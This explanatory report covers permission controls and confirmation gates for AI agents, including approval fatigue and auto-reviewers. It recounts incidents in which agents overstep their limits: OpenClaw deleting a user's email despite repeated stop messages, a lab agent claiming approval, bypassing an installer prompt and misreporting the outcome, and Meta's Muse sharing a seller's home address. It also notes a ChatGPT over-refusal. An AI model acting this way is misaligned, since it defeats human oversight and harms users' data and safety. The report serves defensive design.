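Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the systems they surveyed. Twelve systems kept the user's effort low, eleven expressed policies in a formal language or with other formal methods, and twelve enforced policies deterministically, so that the decision did not depend on a model's judgement. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal policies, but by the survey's count none had both. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came closest to meeting all three aims. AC4A lets users write rules in plain language but does not define its policies formally, and depends on enforcement code from outside tools that may use AI. PRUDENTIA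 has formal policies and deterministic enforcement but asks the user to make decisions on every query.

The survey's own lists make this finding less clear-cut, because one system, FORGE, appears among those with plain-language rules, those with formal policies and those with deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner write that no system "fully" achieves all three aims, so they may have judged FORGE to fall short on one, but they do not say which.

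The three aims are in tension. Plain language is easy for users, but something has to convert it into a formal rule, and the surveyed systems that do this use a model. Having users write the rule themselves avoids the model but takes them more effort. Michael and Roesner still think one system could achieve all three aims. The commercial agents they examined mostly relied on approval prompts instead.

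Ten of the 21 systems guard against a benign agent that goes wrong because of injected instructions or hallucination. This threat is closer to the Meta incident than the attacker the Rule of Two guards against. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

### What narrow permissions cost

Limiting an AI agent's permissions by task removes much more unneeded access than limiting them by department. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the difference with 600 tasks from a fictional company, each with a list of the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Compared with granting all 15, limits by department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by each permission's risk. Adding a small model that predicted permissions from the task description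 raised this to 84.4%.

Posting on the forum is presumably part of an engineer's job, so limiting the agent's permissions by role would probably have left it able to post. Limiting them by task could have removed that ability.

The narrower limits also blocked legitimate work. The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 tasks that Noyan held back for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model from Anthropic, did so in 11% but granted more unnecessary access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this error rate below 10% and its precision at 0.90 or higher, and neither model met both targets at any setting. The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit because it also includes permissions that the system wrongly removed.

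Someone also has to classify the tools, write narrow permission rules and revise them when a tool gains new functions. South and colleagues expect manual, fine-grained authorisation to become unworkable as agents multiply, and they acknowledge that approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege.

These burdens create pressure to widen access. In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, a read-only token is enough for the summary, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. Granting broad access once is easier than adjusting it for every task, and the excess tends to remain because people don't notice unused permissions. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can also push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, an engineer might switch to another agent if the approved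 one cannot post.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily borrow others within limits its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills, and the model has access to the amount each option would use while it plans. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

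The price also rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of those properties that the session has had so far. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third. A property still counts after the agent gives up the permission behind it, because whatever the agent read is still in its context.

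The proposal has not yet been tested in practice. It also would not guarantee that a person sees a post before it goes out, since the system could automatically grant a posting request that fell within the owner's bounds.

Draft-only access would have added little work to the request at Meta. The engineer was going to read the analysis anyway and could have published it with a few clicks. The restriction would be a greater drawback for My Claw, because contacting colleagues is part of what makes it useful.

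## How a confirmation gate works and where it fails

A confirmation gate lets an agent publish messages, but the software holds each one until a person approves it. Under draft-only access, the user has to publish every message by hand, so a gate suits agents whose users sometimes want them to post.

OpenClaw has a gate for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer directly. The gate doesn't cover forum posts, but OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes it in enough detail to show what a gate for posts would need.

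### The steps of a gate

A gate handles a tool call in five steps:

1. The software intercepts the call before it has any effect and checks whether the rules require approval.
2. It shows the user exactly what would happen. For a forum post, that means the full text, the thread, who can read it and whose name will appear on it.
3. It waits, and nothing goes out in the meantime.
4. It records the decision, including who made it and what they approved.
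5. It carries out the action as approved, or tells the agent that the user refused.

OpenClaw first compares the command with an allowlist, a list of commands that may run without approval. Depending on the settings, it then requests approval for every command, only for those not on the list, or for none. If the agent's general settings differ from those on the computer running the command, the stricter ones apply.

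An older copy of *Exec approvals* says the dialog shows the command with all its details, the folder where it would run, the agent requesting it, and the program's exact location on the computer. The user can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it.

The answer has to come from the user through a channel the agent cannot use. In OpenClaw, the user normally answers in a control panel or a Mac app, and the software passes on the approved command. If the agent could press the approval button, or if the software accepted model output as proof that the user had agreed, a command could run without the user's approval.

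### Approving one text for one audience

Minutes or hours can pass between a request and its approval. If an engineer approves "a reply" in general, the agent can rewrite the reply or choose another thread before posting.

For commands on a connected computer, OpenClaw prevents this by preparing a fixed plan before it asks for approval. The plan contains the exact command, the folder and the session the command belongs to. After the user approves, OpenClaw runs the stored plan. If the command, folder, agent or session has changed since the request, it rejects the run as a mismatch.

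A command can also stay the same while a file it uses changes. If the user approves running a script and someone edits that script before it starts, OpenClaw refuses to run it. It also refuses if it can't identify a single file to tie the approval to.

On a forum, the approval has to cover both the text and the destination. Otherwise, an agent could take an answer approved for one colleague and publish it to everyone, or post words the engineer had never read in an approved thread. If the audience grows while a request is waiting, for example because someone opens a restricted thread to the whole company, the gate should require a new approval.

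An "always allow" option weakens this protection. For a command that lists the files in a folder, the user can predict fairly well what a lasting approval will permit. A lasting approval for forum posts would cover text that nobody has written yet. Anthropic limits lasting approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent, to cases where the prompt can show the user everything the approval would allow. Under the same rule, a gate for forum posts could only offer approval one post at a time.

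### When nobody answers

The requesting engineer might have been in a meeting when the agent tried to post. A gate needs a rule for when no one responds, and the safe rule is to treat silence as refusal.

The older version of OpenClaw's gate treated a request that timed out as a denial. According to the current documentation, if the software cannot reach a screen on which to ask for approval, it blocks the command by default. The user can instead have it fall back on the allowlist or allow every command, which can give the agent the most freedom when nobody is monitoring it.

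The agent also has to learn that the action did not happen. Otherwise, it may keep waiting, report a post that does not exist, or look for another way to publish. For this reason, OpenClaw normally sends a denial back into the main agent's session.

With refusal as the default, an agent working overnight may stop at its first request and get nothing done until morning. Delaying a forum reply does little harm, since the colleague just waits longer for an answer and the draft is still there when the engineer returns.

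### The Meta post, screen by screen

Meta has not said whether its agent had a confirmation gate. The table shows how a gate could have handled the request, assuming the engineer used a private chat.

| Screen | What the engineer would have seen | What the software would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A private chat in which the engineer asks for an analysis of the colleague's question | Let the agent read the thread without asking |
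| Analysis | The agent's answer in the same chat | Delivered the answer to the engineer alone |
| Approval request | The full text of a proposed reply, the name of the thread, a list of who could read it, and the label marking it as AI-generated | Held the call to the posting tool |
| Decision | Buttons to publish this reply once or to keep it private | Recorded the choice and the text it applied to |
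| Result | A link to the reply, or a notice that nothing had gone out | Published the stored text, or told the agent that the engineer had refused |

With the gate, the engineer would have known about the reply before anyone else could read it. The list of readers would probably have been the most useful item on the screen, because the answer was meant for the engineer alone and any wider audience would have been obviously wrong.

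If the engineer had kept the reply private, the asking employee would not have received the agent's advice. If the engineer had been away, the request would have expired, with the same result.

All this depends on the gate also covering replies that the agent's software delivers automatically. A gate attached only to the posting tool would never show a confirmation screen for those replies.

### Telling an agent to ask first

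Many users rely instead on a written instruction, such as "ask before you post". As long as the agent follows it, the instruction is hard to distinguish from a gate, because in both cases the agent proposes an action, the user approves it, and the agent carries it out.

The instruction works only if it is in the model's context and the model recognises that it covers the action, stops, waits for an answer, and interprets that answer correctly. An enforced gate doesn't depend on the model for any of this, because ordinary code holds the call whether or not the model remembers the instruction.

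OpenClaw offers both. According to claw-stack, a third-party site about the software, AGENTS.md contains rules "the agent is expected to follow", including which actions need a person's confirmation. The tool policy is a separate settings file. If it denies a tool, the agent cannot call that tool, regardless of what AGENTS.md contains.

A successful trial cannot show that an instruction is as reliable as a gate, because the agent behaves the same way under either one until the model loses, misreads or overrides the instruction. That may not happen until the agent is given a larger task.

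### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known failure of such an instruction also involved someone at Meta, though not one of Meta's own agents. In February 2026, about three weeks before the forum post, Meta's alignment director, Summer Yue, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. Her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend.

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", where it worked well, before connecting it to her real one. According to the posts quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find.

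The agent started deleting email without showing Yue a plan. Willison describes her screenshots, which show the agent's commands alongside her attempts to stop it. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option" and was meant to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes there.

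TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The agent's later message mentioned "hundreds" that it had "bulk-trashed and archived", so some may only have been archived. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. None of these sources gives an exact count or says whether Yue got the emails back.

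Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw condenses the older parts of a long conversation into a summary. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the summary, so it remains Yue's diagnosis. Yue later asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That answer seems to contradict her explanation, but her question had just restated the rule, so it is weak evidence of what was in the model's context while it was deleting emails. Yue also said she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction, which would mean the rule was still in the context but the other instruction outweighed it.

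An enforced gate would have worked in either case, and OpenClaw probably already had one. The older copy of *Exec approvals* calls the project Clawdbot, a name it dropped on 27 January according to Willison's history of its names, which suggests the gate existed before then. The gate covers shell commands, which the agent was using to delete email.

The confirmation gate was probably off. According to a copy of OpenClaw's security documentation saved in May, commands run without approval prompts by default when the software serves one trusted user. The documentation describes this as a deliberate user-experience choice. If the same default applied in February, Yue would have had to turn the prompts on herself.

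Even with prompts on, the allowlist could have undone the protection. In the current version, a user can list a program by name alone. An entry for Yue's email program would then have allowed deleting messages as well as searching for them. To allow searching but not deleting, the user also has to restrict the details of the command.

Like her original instruction, Yue's stop messages could work only if the model followed them. The reports don't establish whether the model had read them before it issued more commands. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

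Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. Depending on how the memory works, this rule may be less likely to disappear during compaction, but it is still an instruction and works only if the model follows it.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her post drew close to 10 million views. It also reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at a conference in Barcelona and called for audits that trace an agent's actions from start to finish. A gate's record of requests and decisions would supply part of such an audit.

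### "With your approval"

An "ask first" rule can also fail without compaction. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that announced it had approval and acted before anyone could respond.

The agent handled daily operations for a research lab at the University of Cincinnati. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run any shell command its account allowed. A second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The first agent's guidelines required it to ask before sending emails or public posts, and before doing "anything you're uncertain about". They also encouraged it to "be resourceful before asking". The software gave neither guideline priority.

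The lab's principal investigator told both agents about a new software tool. The first agent recommended installing it immediately, but the second objected that nobody had checked its security or shown a need for it. The investigator agreed to wait. The second agent messaged the first to "stand down" on the installation, and the first acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked the agent for any insights from the day. The agent answered that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The investigator replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote, in Spanish, that it would install the tool "with your approval", and ran the first installation command in the same turn.

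It then ran a series of commands over several minutes:

- The first installation attempt stopped because the installer asked a question that the agent could not answer interactively.
- The agent ran the installer again with an option that answers "yes" automatically. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the index of the lab's own 17.
- The agent tried to set up a login for the tool, which failed because a program was missing.
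- It installed that program for the whole system and tried the login again, which failed because another program was missing.
- It tried to install the other program with administrator rights, and the computer refused.

Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the investigator noticed that the agent was installing something, asked what it was, and told the agent to stop. This time it stopped. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide program during a routine check the next day, but nobody noticed the 107 add-ons and the damaged index until a fuller investigation three days after the incident.

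The model wrote the phrase "with your approval", which looks like the result of a confirmation step, but no software checked whether the approval existed. "Continué" was ambiguous because the agent had just proposed a solution. A gate would have removed the ambiguity by showing the user one specific command and accepting only an approval or rejection of it.

The installer's question was a kind of confirmation prompt, and it halted the first attempt. But its developers had included an option to skip it, which the agent could choose. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that such prompts should require an approval token from outside the agent. They also recommend separate authorisation whenever an agent moves to a higher level of access, and software that enforces a refusal until someone lifts it. On a forum, the last measure would stop an agent from rewording a rejected post and resubmitting it until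 the engineer gave in.

The agent's breach of the "ask first" rule is less clear than it first appears. The guideline named emails and public posts but not software installation, so installing the tool broke the rule only if the agent was uncertain about what it was doing. The agent broke the stand-down order much more clearly. Cuadros and Maiga stress that this was one incident in a permissive setup, that the agent had already favoured the tool, and that they cannot tell whether the forwarded thread caused the behaviour. Cuadros built and ran the system and took part in the incident, though the account relies mainly on logs.

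The logs matter because the agent's reports were inconsistent. It first told the reviewing agent that the installation had failed because of a missing program, and did not mention lacking permission. It described a policy violation only under structured questioning. A gate's record would show what the user had approved without relying on the agent's account.

Of the changes Cuadros and Maiga list after the incident, the one meant to prevent a repeat was a "zero tolerance" section in AGENTS.md. It is stricter and more specific than the old guideline, but it is still an instruction that works only if the model follows it, so it falls short of the enforced gates they recommend.

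### Five commercial agents

Users of commercial products can't usually inspect how approval works, so they have to trust the settings on the screen. Michael and Roesner tested whether those settings did what they appeared to do. In late May and early June 2026, they examined the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots; ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser; and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex.

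They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they assigned tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent still had access.

| Agent | When it asked the user | What went ahead without a prompt | What the user could control |
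|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | By default, for connected tools | Creating an email draft, even when set to "Needs approval" | Could always allow or block an action, but could not turn off the unannounced approvals |
| Claude Cowork | Before using new permissions, such as deleting files in a folder | Further use of a permission already granted in that session | Could not withdraw folder access from an existing session |
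| ChatGPT, chat mode | For every action covered by a permission | Nothing reported | Could not turn the prompts off or approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, for permissions in its remote browser | Opening Gmail, among other actions | Had no permission settings for the browser |
| Codex | By default | Actions that its auto-reviewer approved, if the user had turned it on | Could turn the auto-reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once |

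An auto-reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Codex had one that users had to turn on. Michael and Roesner concluded that Claude sometimes used one without telling the user.

Their evidence was the email draft, which Claude created without asking even though they had set draft creation to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request had been marked as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from the prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and informed Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper reports no reply.

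It is clear from the log that the setting did not produce a prompt, but less clear that a second model made the decision. Claude's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and a fixed rule that treated drafts as harmless could have produced the same log entry. Either way, the result for the user was the same, and the only way to prevent it was to block the tool.

The agent may have inferred permission to post from the prompt, taking "analyse this question" to mean that the engineer wanted the question answered. An auto-reviewer might read the prompt the same way. Having a second model approve actions helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

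A confirmation gate can also fail because it doesn't cover every route to an action. In chat mode, ChatGPT needed the user's approval to access Gmail, but in agent mode it could reach Gmail through a browser without that prompt. An agent with a browser or a shell often has another route like this. A company that put a gate on its agent's forum tool would also have to consider whether the agent could post through the forum's web page.

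Claude Cowork's permission prompt suggested that a permission would end when the user began a new task. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened that session. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission permanently except through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app.

They also saw automatic review make an agent stricter. ChatGPT refused to send a harmless email that they had worded like a prompt injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks. A user has no more control over such a refusal than over an unwanted approval.

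### Changes since the tests

In early September, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* that Claude could now send and reply to emails in Gmail. This makes the "Needs approval" setting more important, because a user can delete an unexpected draft but can't reliably take back a sent email. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, advised readers against letting Claude send email without their approval.

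The behaviour Michael and Roesner reproduced concerned drafts, so their finding does not establish that Claude would send an email without asking when set to "Needs approval". Anthropic may treat sending differently. Anyone who relies on the setting can test it by asking Claude to email their own address, though one request for approval would not rule out exceptions.

OpenClaw's July documentation describes an optional mode in which commands on the allowlist run immediately and a model, the auto-reviewer, checks the others before the software prompts a person. This reduces interruptions, which matters because people tend to approve requests without reading them when they get too many. However, "approved" in OpenClaw's records can then mean that a model made the decision, so a useful record has to state who or what approved each action.

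### The wrong answer, approved

A gate for forum posts lets the engineer decide whether to publish a reply, but does not check whether the reply is correct. The engineer at Meta might have read the agent's advice, found it convincing and approved it. The employee who asked the question would have received the same wrong answer.

A careful reading would probably have caught an obvious error. If the error was subtle, approval might have made little difference, because recognising a wrong answer often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing a right one, and the engineer had gone to the agent for help with the question.

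Approval could even have made the advice more persuasive. The post was labeled as AI-written, which gave readers some reason to check it. If it had also shown an engineer's approval, the employee who asked the question could reasonably have assumed that a colleague had verified the advice, when the engineer might only have agreed to share it. A gate can avoid this by recording permission to publish separately from any technical review and showing readers which took place.

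## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

A confirmation gate works only if someone reads the request, and people tend to read less carefully as they get more requests. If Meta's agent had asked before every tool call, the engineer would have had to approve reading the thread and searching the documentation as well as posting the reply. The request to post, which was the one that mattered, would have looked much like the others.

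Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, nonetheless found approval prompts in at least 14 of 21 agent systems in production.

### How often people catch a bad request

The largest measurements of approval fatigue come from Anthropic, which sells the auto-reviewer that the results favour. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

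In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. People protecting their own files may do better, since mistakes in the test environment did the testers no harm.

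Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach, but it suggests that they read the plan.

Many users have also bypassed the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

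In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, participants described giving up on reviewing approval requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, which is a problem for software that turns past approvals into standing permission.

### What an auto-reviewer misses

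Auto mode's block rate in the experiment did not fall as sessions got longer, but auto-reviewers make other mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Type of error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
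| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for an unwanted forum post, although it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the auto-reviewer detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the request did not mention.

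The auto-reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. It also withholds tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. At Meta, such a reviewer would have seen the engineer's request for analysis and the agent's call to post a reply. It would not have seen the colleague's question if the agent had fetched it with a tool.

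Anthropic instructs its auto-reviewer to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked the Meta post. But it could also have wrongly taken the request for analysis as consent to reply, the kind of error that causes most of its misses.

Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who choose manual approval may do different work, so the mode itself may not explain the difference.

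Ambiguous requests are harder to judge. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

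### What only the user knows

In Anthropic's experiment, adding human review to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, because the testers blocked just six that auto mode had allowed.

Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, reached a more favourable conclusion about human input. They built a system for comparing ways of dividing permission decisions between a user and software, and used it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three synthetic responders in place of real users. No single assistant worked best in every context. They found that user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but that designers must allow for permission fatigue.

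The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. A model can often recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. The Meta post was more like the reunion email, because the engineer knew whether the analysis was meant to stay private and the software may have had no way to tell.

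Because the responders were synthetic, the Janus experiments can compare designs under assumed behaviour but cannot measure how quickly real people tire.

One of the Janus assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, which saves the user from answering similar prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that the simulations showed a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. An engineer who lets the agent answer a question about office software has not necessarily agreed to let it answer one about access controls. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a related approach in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, with an assistant that predicts a user's future decisions. If such an assistant learns from approvals the user gave without reading the prompts, it will probably approve similar requests.

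### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule for deciding when to ask is that the expected loss a prompt prevents should exceed its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong or unwanted, d is the share of such actions that the reviewer stops, L is the loss from one that goes through, and c is the loss from asking for approval.

Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p × L. A reviewer who stops a share d of the bad actions reduces this to p × (1 − d) × L. The gate therefore prevents an expected loss of p × d × L per action, and it is worth having if that is more than c.

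In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published a more general approach that compared the expected utilities of acting, asking the user, and doing nothing, given the software's uncertainty about what the user wanted.

In an invented example, 2% of an agent's forum posts are wrong or unwanted, each bad post costs $500 on average, and each approval request costs $1 of an engineer's time. The result depends on the detection rate, d. The last three rows of the table use detection rates from Anthropic's testers, who reviewed shell commands rather than forum posts.

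| Share of bad posts stopped (d) | Loss prevented per post | Net result after the $1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | Gain of $4.00 |
| 17%, as early in a session | $1.70 | Gain of $0.70 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | $1.36 | Gain of $0.36 |
| 5%, as after 50 or more prompts | $0.50 | Loss of $0.50 |

The gate is worth having only if the reviewer stops more than 10% of bad posts. A reviewer with the testers' detection rates would exceed that threshold early in a session but not after 50 prompts.

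The rule treats each prompt separately, but every prompt can make the reviewer less attentive to the others. Suppose the agent makes ten posts a day and the engineer, who reviews only those, stops half of the bad posts (d = 50%). The gate then prevents $50 of expected loss a day. If the company adds 90 prompts a day for harmless actions such as opening threads, and d falls to 5%, the gate on posts prevents only $5 of expected loss. The extra prompts cost $90 a day in attention and $45 in bad posts that the engineer no longer catches.

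*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect with a reviewer who tires. In its simulations, asking for approval more often improves protection up to a point and then reduces it. The shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption, so a company can't use the model to determine how many prompts are too many.

The value of d also depends on what is wrong with the post. It is probably higher for an unwanted audience, which the engineer can recognise at once, than for an error in the technical advice.

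A company could also have an auto-reviewer screen the posts and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 posts, of which 200 are bad, and the auto-reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic measured for unwanted and harmless actions. It would flag about 166 bad posts and 39 good ones. The engineer would get about 205 requests instead of 10,000, and would have good reason to read them because about four out of five would be bad. No person would check the other 34 bad posts before they went out.

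### Rare losses and forum replies

L is an average, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose that one bad post in 1,000 leads to an incident costing $2 million. This raises the average loss from $500 to about $2,500. A reviewer who stops only 5% of bad posts then prevents $2.50 of expected loss per post, so the gate is worth its $1 cost again. If only one bad post in 10,000 leads to such an incident, the average loss is about $700 and the same reviewer prevents $0.70 per post, less than the gate costs.

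A company is unlikely to know which of these two figures is closer to the truth, because either is plausible if its agent has made a few hundred bad posts without a disaster.

A gate can be worth adding and still be a weak safeguard. With d at 5%, 19 out of 20 bad posts still go out. If the possible loss is very large, draft-only access prevents unwanted posts better because it doesn't depend on the engineer noticing a request.

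Publishing a forum reply changes only the forum, so it looks low-risk, but it can lead to a loss later if a reader acts on it. L therefore depends on how likely someone is to follow the reply and how much harm that would do. A wrong answer about where to find a document might waste ten minutes, but one about access settings could expose data. The agent uses the same tool for both, so a developer who assigns a single risk level to "post a reply" will probably base it on the many replies that do no harm.

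### Four ways to rank actions

Nobody can estimate p, d, L and c for every tool call, so developers usually sort actions into classes. They can rank them by whether the action is reversible, how sensitive the data is, who will see the result, or whether other people will rely on it.

**Reversibility** is the easiest of these for software to check. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting the auto-reviewer, because version control lets the user inspect the changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. But undoing an action may not undo its consequences. Meta could delete the forum post, but that would not have closed the access the employee had opened.

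Whether an action needs approval can depend on its **audience**, even when the tool is the same. Before Claude Code sends code to a repository, the auto-reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In an internal case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The auto-reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

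Approval can depend on the **sensitivity** of the content. An agent might need approval to send a password or a customer record to anyone, even a colleague. This criterion would probably not have covered the Meta post, since technical advice can be wrong without containing anything secret.

**Reliance** concerns what people will do with the result. Instructions, promises and statements of fact rank high because someone may act on them without checking. This criterion fits the Meta post best, but it is hard to automate because software would have to interpret both the message and the reader's situation. A rough substitute would be to require approval for any reply containing an instruction to run a command or change a setting.

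### The home address on Facebook Marketplace

A case involving Muse, Meta's consumer agent, is a useful test of the audience criterion. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. On 28 September, the Guardian reported what happened, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises its account.

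A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse, writing from Robb's account, agreed on a price and sent Robb's home address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes.

Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but said he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (IT之家, 2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta said the company had repeatedly found, in other, similar complaints, that Muse was following users' direct instructions. On the day of the Guardian's report, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is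 a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

The disagreement is partly about what a seller permits by entering a pickup location. Buyers eventually need the address, so the seller could reasonably expect the agent to share it. But entering it doesn't mean the seller has agreed to a particular buyer, price and time.

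Only one person received the address in this message, but that person was a stranger who could come to Robb's door. The Meta forum post reached more people, all of them presumably colleagues. Ranking by the number of readers would have put this message near the bottom, so a useful audience criterion has to account for who the recipients are and whether the user expects them to receive the message.

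| Criterion | Forum post at Meta | Address sent by Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Meta could delete the post but not undo what a reader had done | The buyer could not unlearn the address |
| Audience | Colleagues, although the answer was for one engineer | One stranger |
| Sensitivity | Probably low, though nobody has published the advice | High |
| Reliance | An employee followed the advice | A family travelled to the address |

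The "I'm here" message went to the same person and contained no sensitive data that the buyer did not already have, so a check of audience and sensitivity would not have flagged it. The buyer waited because of the message, so it would have been flagged by a check for whether someone would rely on it.

According to SiliconANGLE, Muse already has a tool called Sentinel that monitors everything leaving the agent's virtual machine and checks whether an existing policy authorises it. Nobody has reported how Sentinel treated the message to Usman. If a policy allowed Muse to message buyers, Sentinel could have let the address through as part of an authorised conversation.

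A single approval prompt before Muse sent the address would probably have been enough if it showed the buyer's name, the price and the pickup time. Robb could have answered it without technical knowledge, and one prompt per sale would cause little fatigue.

### Official guidance

Singapore launched a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, it covers limits on agents' powers, human accountability, technical controls and user responsibility. IMDA, the regulator behind the framework, advises organisations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

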